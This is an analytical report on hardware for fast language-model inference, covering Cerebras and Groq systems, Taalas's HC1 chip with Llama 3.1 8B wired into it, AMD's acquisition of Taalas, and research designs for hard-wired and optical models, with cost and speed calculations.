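| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Groq rack | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis | Nvidia's own test system |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 120 billion | Cerebras | 3,000 | Cerebras | Public cloud service |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | undisclosed | Cerebras | more than 1,000 | OpenAI | Preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers |
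| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | Cerebras | Dedicated business contracts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | Cerebras | up to 750 | OpenAI | Limited preview, no price in the announcement |

Reading weights no longer limits the speed of these systems. At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes 290 microseconds. Gemma 4's weights take up 62 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the Groq rack could read them in less than two microseconds. Nearly all of the time must go to other things, mostly the long chain of steps that each wait for the one before. Erdil's conclusion that delays matter more than bandwidth therefore applies even more strongly here than on GPUs.

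The next Cerebras system, the CS-4, has the same wafer and the same 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory but runs at twice the clock rate, which should shorten nearly every step on the wafer. The CS-4 also uses nearly twice the power, so the energy per token hardly changes. Xie and colleagues expect it to reach nearly 4,000 tokens a second on leading models, compared with 2,000 for the CS-3. The CS-3 figure is almost three times the speed OpenAI offers for Sol on that system, so both figures are probably too high for the largest models.

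### How much sooner a whole task finishes

A model working on a long task also waits for searches, tests and other programs, which a Cerebras wafer doesn't speed up. In Cerebras's own comparison, the Ultrafast version of Sol was 5.6 times as fast as the standard version at completing a sample of professional tasks, and 6.9 times as fast on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems.

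By Amdahl's law, if writing tokens became 14 times as fast and nothing else changed, the 5.6-fold gain on the professional tasks means that writing took up about 88 per cent of the original time. For the exam questions the share is 92 per cent. Even an infinitely fast chip would then speed up the professional tasks by less than nine times and the exam questions by less than thirteen. These shares are approximate, because Cerebras chose the tasks and the factor of 14 is a maximum.

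### Nvidia's deal with Groq

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired much of its staff, including Ross, in a deal the press reported at $20 billion. The licence is non-exclusive, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). Two former Groq engineers who are suing the company's old board say the total comprised a $17 billion licence fee and $3 billion of Nvidia stock for the engineers who moved. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* reports that Nvidia's accounts value the technology itself at only $2.5 billion. The accounts record another $14.4 billion as goodwill, mainly for the workforce and what it might develop next.

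In March 2026 Nvidia announced its first product from the deal, the Groq 3 LPX, which is the rack of 256 LP30 chips that Artificial Analysis later tested. On 24 August Nvidia said the rack was in full production and that Nebius, a company that rents out AI hardware, would be the first AI cloud to adopt it. Groq has stopped designing chips. It now runs data centres and is installing LPX racks, which Nvidia built on Groq's technology.

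### Dividing the work between GPUs and SRAM chips

A single LPX rack can't hold a very large model, so Nvidia sells it as a companion to a Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia describes several ways to split the work between the two racks.

In the simplest arrangement, the GPUs process the prompt and send the finished KV cache to the LPX rack once, and the rack generates the answer. The rack needs enough SRAM to hold both the weights and the cache.

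For larger models, the two racks can split every layer. The GPUs handle attention, because the KV cache grows with every user and every token and needs their large memory. The LPUs handle the feed-forward step, which applies most of the layer's weights and contains the experts, if the model has any. These weights are the same for all users and never grow, so an operator can buy enough LPUs to hold them. However, the intermediate results must cross between the racks in every layer for each token, which adds delays to the serial chain. To keep both kinds of chip busy during the transfers, the software alternates between several small batches.

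The racks can also split speculative decoding, with the small model on the LPUs and the large one on the GPUs. Each rack keeps its own KV cache, and only the small model's guesses and the results of the large model's check pass between them.

At the Hot Chips conference in August, Nvidia's engineers said that adding LPUs could raise the speed for each user up to fivefold. But ServeTheHome noted that the system's total output per watt falls as the LPUs take over more of the work. It also reported that one LPX rack produces a total of 11,000 tokens a second with the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4. At the speed Artificial Analysis measured, that is enough for only about three answers at a time.

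Nvidia also claims up to 35 times the GB200's output per megawatt at 400 tokens a second per user. That figure is a projection for a model with two trillion weights, published before the rack shipped. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the GB200 couldn't reach 300 tokens a second per user, even with a smaller model.

Cerebras now also pairs its chips with AMD's GPUs, which process prompts in its cloud service, and expects the combination to produce up to five times as many tokens per megawatt, according to Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026).

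### What the purchases show about demand

OpenAI has made the largest commitment to fast serving, agreeing to buy 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras between 2026 and 2028 in a contract worth more than $20 billion. It also has an option to buy another 1,250 megawatts. SemiAnalysis estimates that one megawatt can serve 256 simultaneous requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, 750 megawatts could serve about 190,000 simultaneous requests to a model of that size.

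OpenAI is paying less for speed than the contract price, because it also gets a stake in Cerebras. It lent the company $1 billion and received the right to buy 33 million shares for almost nothing, though it can buy most of them only as Cerebras delivers the capacity. Xie and colleagues value these shares at up to $2.7 billion, or about a tenth of the revenue Cerebras expects from the contract. The shares are worth more if Cerebras succeeds, so OpenAI has a reason to buy from it besides any demand for fast tokens.

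Nvidia's $20 billion deal is harder to interpret. It shows that the leading GPU maker thought it needed an SRAM chip, after years of selling systems without one. But most of the price was for engineers, and the deal also turned a competitor into a customer.

Sales of fast tokens give more direct evidence. Cerebras's adjusted revenue from cloud and related services more than tripled in a year to $144.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, and new customers paid higher prices. The company has also signed Microsoft and Oracle. Demand for Ultrafast exceeded supply. Cerebras's chief executive said the company lacked the capacity to launch it broadly, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). Cerebras is also behind schedule on its OpenAI contract because of a shortage of data centres, according to the German investor report *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*.

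SemiAnalysis reports that 80 per cent of its own AI spending in April 2026 went on the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, which cost six times the standard price. When Anthropic released the more capable Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many SemiAnalysis engineers stayed with the older model, giving up some quality for speed. As a firm of well-paid specialists, SemiAnalysis is hardly a typical customer.

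These chips are still a small part of the market. Cerebras's total sales for the quarter were $231 million. Nvidia's data-centre sales in its latest quarter were $107.6 billion, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), more than 450 times as much. When OpenAI introduced its first model on Cerebras, it said that GPUs still produce the most cost-effective tokens for general use. Customers will pay extra for serial speed in some work, such as programming while a person waits. We won't know how many would pay the full cost of 750 tokens a second until OpenAI sells Ultrafast widely at a published price.

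## Taalas's chip with a language model built into it

Cerebras and Groq keep a model's weights in SRAM, so an operator can load a different model whenever a better one comes out. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, gave up the ability to change models so that it could fit more weights on each chip. Its first processor, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in July 2024, because the chip's wiring encodes the model's eight billion weights. Taalas claims that the HC1 generates a single answer at about 17,000 tokens a second.

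### Weights stored as wiring

SRAM uses six transistors per bit because the bit has to be rewritable. The HC1 instead uses mask ROM (read-only memory), according to *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), a note from the analyst firm Futurum. A mask is a patterned plate that a factory uses to print a layer of a chip. At each point in a grid, the pattern either includes an electrical connection or leaves it out, which stores the bit. Nobody can change the bit after manufacture, so the cell needs no circuitry for writing, and one transistor per bit can be enough.

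Without that saving, the model wouldn't fit on the chip. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, close to the maximum of 858 that chip-printing equipment can expose at once. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process that is several years old. If every transistor belonged to an SRAM cell, the chip could hold only 1.1 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at its original 16 bits per weight, and 3 gigabytes even at 3 bits. The HC1 has about 6.6 transistors per weight, including those that do the arithmetic, whereas SRAM would need 18 just to store a 3-bit weight.

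Each weight sits beside the circuits that multiply by it. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's co-founder Ljubisa Bajic writes that this removes the need for HBM, advanced packaging, fast external links and liquid cooling, which make up much of the cost of a GPU system.

Some data still have to change while the model runs, and the HC1 has ordinary SRAM for those. One part holds the KV cache. Another holds low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour without touching the built-in ones. If W is a fixed table of weights and x the list of numbers that enters it, an adapter changes the layer's output from W·x to

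W·x + A·(B·x)

where A and B are two thin tables. For a W of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A might have 16 columns and B 16 rows. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. Adapters work well for teaching a model a format, a tone or a narrow task. They are a weaker tool for adding a large body of new knowledge, and they can't turn a small model into a much more capable one. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article, sees "endless possibilities" for people who are good at training adapters, which seems too optimistic for a model of this size.

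### What happens in 59 microseconds

At 17,000 tokens a second, each token takes 59 microseconds. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which leaves 1.8 microseconds for each. In that time the HC1 has to do four matrix multiplications in sequence, plus the attention step. By Erdil's figures, a group of Nvidia GPUs takes about 6.8 microseconds just to start an all-reduce, the operation that adds up partial sums from different GPUs. The HC1 would get through more than three layers in that time.

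The HC1 has only roughly 3 to 5 times the raw bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. Using 3 gigabytes of weights 17,000 times a second is equivalent to reading 51 trillion bytes a second, or up to twice that if most of the weights have 6 bits. Rubin reads 19.2 trillion bytes a second from its HBM. The whole model fits easily on one Rubin GPU, so the GPU wouldn't have to exchange results with others, and at 4 bits per weight it could read the model about 4,800 times a second. In practice, GPUs serve small models at a fraction of such limits. The best GPU service for Llama 3 8B in 2024 generated about 400 tokens a second.

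Cerebras's wafer can read its memory several hundred times as fast as the HC1 uses its weights, yet by Taalas's comparison the wafer runs this model much more slowly. Most of the HC1's speed must therefore come from shorter delays. The HC1 doesn't have to launch programs, wait for a second chip or determine where the next weights are.

### Company figures and outside evidence

Nearly all the numbers published about the HC1 come from Taalas.

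| Claim | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for one user | about 17,000 tokens per second | Taalas's laboratory, with 1,000-token prompts and answers |
| Power | around 200 watts | Taalas, as quoted by Futurum |
| Cost to build | one-twentieth of competing systems | Taalas |
| Power compared with competitors | one-tenth | Taalas |
| Cost per million tokens | about $0.0075 | The Kaitchup, with no independent check |
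| DeepSeek R1 on many chips | about 12,000 tokens per second, $0.076 per million | Simulation |

In Taalas's speed comparison, Artificial Analysis measured the Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras systems, Nvidia supplied the figure for its H200 GPU, and Taalas tested the B200 and the HC1. The trade press has mostly repeated the results. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator and attributes the speed figure to the manufacturer. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), published on the Russian site ixbt.com in November, nine months after the launch, still attributed the figure to Taalas's own measurements.

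Taalas opened the chip to the public through a chatbot and, for people who applied, through a programming interface. Outsiders can use the chatbot to judge the quality of the answers, but it isn't a good way to check the speed. At the claimed rate, a 1,000-token answer takes 59 milliseconds to write. A message from Europe to North America and back takes longer than that, so someone who timed the answers would mainly measure the internet connection. Any speed displayed by the service would also be Taalas's own figure.

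A commenter in sidnarsipur's Hacker News thread *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)* lists a speed of 15,000 tokens a second and a chip area of 880 square millimetres, and credits the whole list to Taalas's website. The speed may come from a different test of the same chip. The area is probably a mistake, since a chip that large wouldn't fit in one lithography exposure.

Taalas claims that the HC1 uses a tenth of the power, but it's unclear what it is comparing the chip with. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) takes the comparison to be with Cerebras's chip. If so, Taalas must have either compared power per unit of something, perhaps per token, or counted a whole server of HC1s, because Cerebras's CS-3 draws 25 kilowatts, 125 times as much as a single HC1.

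Energy per token is the fairer measure. At 200 watts and 17,000 tokens a second, the HC1 uses 12 millijoules per token, or about 1.5 trillionths of a joule per weight. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights per token, so the earlier estimates for a GB200 rack work out to 2.6 trillionths of a joule per weight when each user gets 25 tokens a second, and 84 trillionths when each gets 200. The comparison is rough because the models, number formats and prompts differ. It suggests that the HC1 uses far less energy than a GPU that serves each user quickly, but perhaps saves less than half the energy of one that serves large batches slowly.

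### What Taalas gave up

To fit the model on one chip, Taalas stored some weights in 3 bits and the rest in 6. Storing a weight in 3 bits means rounding it to one of eight levels, and the errors add up over 32 layers. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the model somewhat worse than the same model on a GPU, but gives no test scores. The speed comparison also slightly favors Taalas, because a GPU would run faster with smaller weights too. Taalas chose its own 3-bit format because no standard existed when the design work began, and it plans to use standard 4-bit floating-point numbers in its second generation.

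The SRAM also limits how much text the model can work with. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers in each of its 32 layers, which takes about 66 kilobytes at one byte per number. The 2,000 tokens in Taalas's speed test need about 130 megabytes, or about 6 billion transistors of SRAM. Meta designed the model to handle 128,000 tokens, which would need 8.4 gigabytes, far more than the chip could hold even if it contained nothing else. Taalas describes the context length as configurable, and storing the keys and values at lower precision would make room for more tokens, but not for roughly 60 times as many. Without external memory, a chip like this can't handle the typical prompts of programming tools, which had a median length of about 96,000 tokens in SemiAnalysis's sample.

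The chip's biggest compromise is its model, Llama 3.1 8B. It was small when Meta released it, and by 2026 developers had far better models of every size. Bajic writes that Taalas picked it because it was small and freely available, and that it is "clearly not on the leading edge".

Taalas expected to have a mid-sized reasoning model on the same HC1 platform in its laboratory in spring 2026. The model would presumably need several chips, since eight billion weights already fill nearly the largest chip a factory can print. Taalas then planned to build a leading model into a denser and faster second-generation chip, the HC2, and deploy it in winter. In August, however, the existing Taalas chip still ran the small Llama model, according to *AMD macht ernst* (2026), a report on the German financial site finanzen.net, and the ixbt.com report from November describes no newer one.

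The simulation of DeepSeek R1 gives some idea of what Taalas hopes for. At 12,000 tokens a second, each token takes 83 microseconds, or about 1.4 microseconds for each of the model's 61 layers. That is less time per layer than the built chip takes for Llama, although R1's layers are larger and the data would have to cross between many chips. Faster circuits or producing more than one token per pass could explain some of the difference. The simulated price of 7.6 cents per million tokens is close to the 4 cents that a GB200 rack achieves at 25 tokens a second, and about a nineteenth of what the rack costs at 200 tokens a second. If a real system came close to these figures, slow service would no longer be the cheap option for a large model. Until someone builds one, nobody can tell how much the links between chips would slow it down.

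### A new model in two months

Designing a chip from scratch takes years, and a full set of masks is expensive. Taalas avoids most of that time and expense by keeping nearly all of the chip the same from one model to the next.

A factory makes a chip's transistors first, then covers them with a dozen or more layers of metal wiring, each with its own masks. The connections that encode the weights are in just a few of those layers. To build in a different model, Taalas's software converts the new weights into a new pattern of connections, and the factory makes new masks for those few layers only. Everything below them stays the same, so the factory can produce wafers up to that point in advance and store them. When the new masks arrive, it only has to add the remaining layers before cutting, packaging and testing the chips. An advanced wafer usually spends around three months in the factory,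 and starting from a stored one saves most of that time.

Taalas says it can produce finished hardware within two months of receiving a model it has never seen. The method makes this plausible, especially for a retrained version of the same model, where only the values of the weights change. A model with a different number of layers, or a different kind of attention, also has to fit the circuits underneath. Taalas claims that its platform can handle any model, but the public has so far seen only one, so it hasn't been possible to check either claim.

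Large models also have to be split across many different chips. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, enough to fill 84 HC1s, and each chip would store a different part of the model and need its own pattern. The one-off cost grows with the number of different chips, even if the customer wants only one of each, and mask costs are already a central problem for a model of 120 billion weights.

### How long the chip has to stay useful

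Epoch AI found in 2026 that a model stays at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. A developer who sent Taalas the weights on the day of release would get the chips back around the time a competitor took the lead. Sending the weights earlier would help, but developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before its release.

Losing the top place doesn't make a model useless, of course. How long a hard-wired chip has to keep earning depends on what it cost. Let F be the one-off cost of building in a model, n the number of chips, c the cost of each finished board, R the revenue from an hour of continuous work, u the share of the time that the chip is busy, and h the hourly cost of running it. With 730 hours in a month,

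months to break even = (F/n + c) / (730 × (u·R − h))

At 17,000 tokens a second, an HC1 generates 61 million tokens an hour. Cerebras was charging 10 cents per million tokens for the same model in February 2026, according to The Kaitchup. At that price, an HC1 in constant use would bring in $6.12 an hour. Its electricity would cost only 2 cents an hour, at 200 watts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

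The other inputs are guesses, because Taalas hasn't published them. Suppose the masks, engineering and testing for a new model cost $5 million, each board costs $3,000, and power and hosting come to 6 cents an hour. Those figures are roughly consistent with the claimed cost of $0.0075 per million tokens, which implies about $4,000 per chip for a year of continuous use. Suppose also that the chips are busy half the time.

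| Chips built | Tokens sold per day | Months to break even at $0.10 per million | Months to break even at $0.02 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73 billion | 24 | 132 |
| 1,000 | 730 billion | 3.7 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 7.3 trillion | 1.6 | 8.7 |

Only the case with 10,000 chips and the higher price pays for itself within seven weeks, and it requires customers for 7.3 trillion tokens a day from one small model. The chip's speed is a disadvantage here, because a few hundred chips could meet a large demand, and the $5 million would then be divided among only those few hundred. Prices have also tended to fall quickly in the last few years, so a seller who counted on 10 cents might soon get 2. But some customers would pay more than the usual price for answers this fast.

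A comparison with rewritable chips gives another estimate of how long a hard-wired chip must stay in use. When a better model appears, the owner of a GPU can load it, while the owner of an HC1 can only add an adapter or replace the chip. Suppose a general-purpose system stays useful for 60 months and a hard-wired one with the same output costs a twentieth as much, as Taalas claims. The owner could then replace the hard-wired system every three months without spending more on hardware. Including the one-off cost of each new model would make that period longer. If the hard-wired system costs a fifth as much instead, each one has to last at least a year.

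### Work that an older model can do

Cerebras was still selling access to Llama 3.1 8B in February 2026, 19 months after its release, so some customers clearly keep using a model long after better ones appear. These customers tend to have narrow, repetitive jobs, such as sorting messages, pulling names and amounts out of forms, checking text against a fixed list of rules, or turning speech transcripts into commands. Once such a system works well enough, a better model adds little, and switching means testing everything again. Adapters can handle small changes in the task, but the weights built into the chip can't be changed even if someone finds a fault in them, which matters for correction and security.

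Research, difficult programming and open-ended assistance are at the other extreme. People doing this work usually want the best model they can get, and a mistake may cost more than all the tokens. A fast model can sometimes make up for lower quality by making many attempts, if each one is easy to check. Engineers at SemiAnalysis stayed with an older Claude model for its fast mode, but that model was one generation behind the best, and Llama 3.1 8B is much further behind.

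A hard-wired small model could also speed up a large one on GPUs by speculative decoding. In the earlier example, Llama 3 8B predicted five tokens at a time for Llama 3 70B, and the pair took 2.8 milliseconds per token. The small model's five passes took up more than half of each round. At the HC1's claimed speed, they would take 0.3 milliseconds instead of about 5. Each round would then take 4.6 milliseconds and yield 3.4 tokens on average. That is 1.4 milliseconds per token, so the large model would generate text twice as fast. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the two systems have to exchange messages and the rounded weights would probably make the small model's predictions less accurate. The small model also has to predict the large one's output well, so when the operator replaces the large model, the chip may need an adapter or a replacement too.

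### AMD's purchase

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). It didn't disclose the price. The sale closed on 17 November, according to 박 (2026), *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, a report on the Korean news site iNews24. Citing AMD's quarterly filing from that month, the report gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions.

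The unconditional part is therefore about $1.5 billion, nearly seven times the $219 million that Taalas had raised from investors. Bajic says a team of 24 brought the HC1 to market for $30 million. AMD is very unlikely to have paid $1.5 billion just for sales of a chip with an outdated 8-billion-weight model. Futurum argues that it was also buying the two-month cycle from model to chip and a group of experienced designers. SiliconANGLE notes that Bajic previously ran Tenstorrent, another AI chip company. Several of his colleagues came from AMD or Tenstorrent.

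Nvidia's deal with Groq eight months earlier cost much more, but Groq already had chips that could run many different models. AMD has also teamed up with Cerebras, which gives it access to two very different ways of serving models faster than a GPU can. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July that no single kind of chip suits every job, but that GPUs would keep most of the AI market because they are flexible. AMD hasn't said which of its products will contain Taalas's technology, or when they will go on sale.

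## Designs for building larger models into hardware

Taalas's eight billion weights nearly fill the largest chip a factory can print, and the biggest open models have more than a hundred times as many. Several research groups have proposed ways to build in more weights. None has made a chip that runs a language model, so nearly all the figures for these designs come from simulations and calculations.

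### Why the direct approach would cost $6 billion

The most detailed proposal is for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has 4-bit weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe the design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*.

The direct approach gives every weight its own circuit, which multiplies its input by that weight and adds the result to a running sum. A multiplier built for one fixed weight is about a sixth the size of one that accepts any 4-bit weight, but the multiplier and adder together still need a little over 200 transistors. A 5-nanometre process fits about 138 million transistors on a square millimetre. At that density, a model with 120 billion weights would take up about 176,000 square millimetres, or more than 200 chips of the largest size a factory can print.

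Every chip in this design would hold different weights and so need its own mask set, whereas Cerebras prints the same pattern 84 times on a wafer. At the team's estimate of $30 million per set, the masks alone would cost over $6 billion. Mask prices are uncertain, and *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialised AI chips, leaves them out of its cost model because companies seldom disclose what they pay and estimates vary widely.

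### Adding before multiplying

Liu and his co-authors shrink the circuits by using the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of up to 2,880 inputs, and many of those inputs share a weight. If three of them have the weight a, then

a·x₁ + a·x₂ + a·x₃ = a·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

The circuit can therefore add up the inputs that share a weight and multiply once per group, which takes 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The additions are also simpler because the inputs arrive one bit at a time, lowest bit first. On each clock tick, the circuit only has to count how many wires in each group carry a 1.

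For each output, the chip has 16 regions, one for each possible weight value. A wire runs from each input to the region for its weight, so the weight is stored only in the wire's route. The team calls this metal embedding. It takes about one-fifteenth of the area of the direct approach. In a trial layout of a table with 1,024 rows and 128 columns, the block, including its arithmetic, was 5 per cent smaller than the SRAM needed just to store the same weights.

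Metal embedding encodes the weights only in layers 8 to 11 of the wiring above the transistors, so everything else can be the same on every chip. The designers don't know in advance how many inputs will share each weight, so they give each output 106 small counters with 32 places each, and those wiring layers assign the counters to weights. This gives 3,392 places for 2,880 inputs, or 512 to spare. Inputs that share a weight form a group, and each of the 16 groups leaves at most 31 places empty, or 496 in total, so there are always enough places.

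As a result, all 16 chips in the design can share 60 of their 70 masks, including every mask for extreme ultraviolet light, the most expensive kind. The team's totals imply that the 60 shared masks cost about $27.7 million and the other ten about $2.3 million per chip. The full set then costs

27.7 + 16 × 2.3 = about $65 million

instead of $480 million for 16 separate sets. When the developer retrains the model, the factory only has to replace the ten individual masks for each chip, at a total of $37 million. Taalas saves money in much the same way.

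### How fast the simulated system is for one user

The team went further than a rough estimate. It designed the circuits in detail, used commercial software to place and wire them, and checked that they would run at 1 gigahertz. It then simulated the complete system, with these results:

| Simulated system for gpt-oss-120B | |
|---|---|
| Chips | 16, of 827 mm² each |
| Total output | 249,960 tokens per second |
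| Power | 6.9 kilowatts |
| Energy efficiency | 36 tokens per joule |
| Cost of the first version | $184 million |
| Cost of each weight update | $44.3 million |

Using the same method, the team estimates that the first version would cost $38 million for Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, and $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion. The Llama 3 estimate is at least plausible, since Taalas says it spent $30 million to bring its Llama chip to market.

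The total output of 249,960 tokens a second is shared among many users. The model has 36 layers, each with its own circuits, and the design divides each layer's work into six stages. This makes a pipeline of 216 stages, which can work on 216 requests at once. Each token has to pass through all 216 stages before the next token of the same answer can start. If the pipeline is full, each answer advances at about 1,160 tokens a second (249,960/216).

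A single user wouldn't get a faster answer. To generate 249,960 tokens a second in sequence, the system would have to complete a layer every 0.11 microseconds. But each layer involves about half a dozen exchanges between chips, and each exchange takes up to 0.1 microseconds over the links.

Liu and colleagues report that the system has 5,555 times the throughput of an H100 and 85 times that of Cerebras's WSE-3. They calculated the second figure by dividing their system's simulated total throughput by the 2,940 tokens a second they measured on Cerebras's public cloud service. That measurement is almost exactly the 3,000 tokens a second that Cerebras advertises for a single answer from this model, so the comparison is almost certainly between 216 users on the hard-wired design and one user on the WSE-3. The hard-wired design would generate a single answer at only about 40 per cent of the speed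 Cerebras already offers.

### What an H100 can do with a full batch

The 5,555-fold advantage implies that an H100 produces only 45 tokens a second. The team measured this on a real GPU and says it tuned each system for the best throughput, but doesn't give the batch size. The figure looks like the speed of a single request, and it seems slow even for that. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates from the time needed to read 38 gigabytes that an H100 could generate about 90 tokens a second for one user of a 70-billion-weight model. But gpt-oss-120B uses only 4 of the 128 experts in each layer, or about 5 billion weights per token, so it should run much faster.

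By a rough calculation, an H100 running a batch of 100 requests would produce about 3,000 tokens a second in total, or about 30 for each user. The model's weights take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each. With texts of 2,000 tokens, as in the team's test, the KV caches for 100 requests add about 8 gigabytes, so everything fits in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A batch of 100 uses nearly all the experts, so the GPU has to read about 68 gigabytes per pass. At three-quarters of its rated bandwidth this takes 27 milliseconds, and fixed delays might add 5 more.

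If the GPU generates 3,000 tokens a second, the hard-wired system's throughput advantage falls from 5,555-fold to about 83-fold, and the system needs 16 chips to achieve that. Its advantage in energy per token falls from 1,047-fold to about 16-fold. The GPU would still take about 40 times as long to answer each user.

### Why the energy saving hardly affects the cost

Even with the H100 at 45 tokens a second, the hard-wired system's advantage is only 8.57-fold in tokens per dollar, compared with 1,047-fold in energy efficiency. The cost comparison covers eight hard-wired systems and 10,000 H100s over three years, and assumes that the owner updates the weights twice.

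| Cost over three years ($ million) | Eight hard-wired systems | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, including design and masks | 184 | 300 |
| Servers, networks and data centre | 2 | 185 |
| Electricity | 0.2 | 45 |
| Two weight updates | 89 | 0 |
| Total | 275 | 530 |
| Tokens per second | 2.0 million | 0.45 million |

Electricity makes up less than 9 per cent of the GPUs' cost, so even free electricity would reduce their cost per token only slightly. The hard-wired systems use almost no electricity by comparison, but their owner has to pay for masks and engineering. These systems cost a little over half as much as the GPUs and produce 4.44 times as many tokens, so the GPUs' cost per token is 8.57 times as high. Without the two updates, it would be 12.65 times as high.

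This advantage disappears if an H100 produces more than about 386 tokens a second (45 × 8.57), which it would with a modest batch. If each H100 produced 3,000 tokens a second, about 670 of them would match the output of the eight hard-wired systems and cost about $35 million over the three years, an eighth of what those systems would cost.

The hard-wired design could still become cheaper than GPUs at a larger scale, because nearly all its costs are one-off. For $275 million, a buyer could run about 5,200 H100s for three years. At 3,000 tokens a second each, they would match the output of about 62 hard-wired systems. An operator would therefore need demand for at least 1.3 trillion tokens a day from this one model for three years before the hard-wired version became cheaper. That threshold would be higher if the comparison included the cost of building the extra systems or used newer GPUs,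 and lower if customers paid extra for speed.

### The data that can't be built in

The hard-wired circuits that hold the weights fill 69 per cent of the simulated chip's area but draw only 25 per cent of its power, partly because most of the experts are idle at any moment. The memory for the KV cache, the connections to HBM and the links between chips together draw 64 per cent. Making the hard-wired circuits more efficient could therefore cut the chip's power by at most a quarter.

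A factory can't build the KV cache into a chip, because the cache depends on each user's text. With long texts, the time to read the cache becomes the main limit on speed. In gpt-oss-120B, half of the layers attend to only the last 128 tokens. The other half together store about 37 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or 3.7 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. The 16 chips' fast on-chip buffers hold 5.1 gigabytes in total, enough for one such text, and the rest has to go in HBM. If each chip's HBM were as fast as an H100's, the 16 chips could read 53.6 trillion bytes a second, enough for about 14,500 tokens a second across all users at that text length. That is less than 6 per cent of the simulated total, and with 216 users each would get about 67 tokens a second instead of 1,160.

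*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a design for small devices, has the same difficulty at a much smaller scale. It uses models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or +1, and stores two weights in a single transistor by connecting each of the transistor's two ends to one of three wires. In simulations based on a finished layout, this fits about ten times as many bits into a given area as an earlier digital design of the same type.

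To reduce memory traffic, the chip keeps the KV cache of the first 32 tokens on board, because the model reads the earliest tokens most often. This avoids 43.6 per cent of the reads from external memory for a text of 128 tokens, but the saving shrinks quickly as texts get longer. By the same arithmetic, it would be about 0.6 per cent for a text of 10,000 tokens.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) leaves the KV cache off the chip. It puts the weights into a cheap chip that plugs into a laptop, and the laptop's own processor handles attention. In Li's energy model, each multiplication takes a fiftieth of the energy it takes on a GPU, but this assumes that the GPU fetches every weight from memory for a single use, with no batching. Li also tested 64 hard-wired multipliers on a reconfigurable chip, where ordinary ones needed 1.81 times as much logic. Attention is again the limit.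 Li estimates that the hard-wired chip would finish its part of a token in 64 microseconds, while the laptop would take 50 to 100 milliseconds, limiting the user to 10 to 20 tokens a second.

### A model made of glass

*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the KV cache as a reason to go beyond read-only memory. It proposes using a physical process, such as light passing through glass, to carry out most or all of a forward pass. In principle, this could include the steps in which changing data interact, which hard-wired digital chips still handle in the usual way.

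The main example is a long glass tube. Its refractive index (how much the glass slows light) varies from point to point, and this pattern takes the place of the weights. A spatial light modulator encodes the input as a pattern of bright and dark spots across a laser pulse. Each tiny change in the glass scatters or delays part of the light, and the parts then reinforce or cancel each other. A grid of detectors at the far end measures the result.

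With weak light, the tube does a single matrix multiplication, because the light wave at each output point is a weighted sum of the waves at the input points. A neural network also needs nonlinear steps, since any number of plain matrix multiplications in a row is equivalent to just one. Intense light can provide these through the Kerr effect, in which light changes the refractive index of the glass it passes through:

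n = n₀ + n₂·I

Here n₀ is the index the designers built in, I is the intensity of the light, and n₂ is a very small constant of the material. The index changes with the brightness of the light at each point, so the glass affects each input differently. Because n₂ is so small, the pulse has to be extremely intense. For a tube with a trillion weights, the calculated peak power is 44 megawatts, lasting about a trillionth of a second.

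### The case for 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ weights

The largest model sizes in the proposal are based on the volume of glass. A feature reliably affects light if it is about as wide as the light's wavelength in the glass, roughly a micrometre. If each cubic micrometre counts as one weight, a litre of glass holds 10¹⁵ weights and a cubic metre holds 10¹⁸.

| Weights | Size of the glass | Optical energy per pass | GPU energy per pass | Optical time per pass | GPU time per pass |
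|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 0.1 millijoules | 1 joule | 0.1 microseconds | 25 milliseconds |
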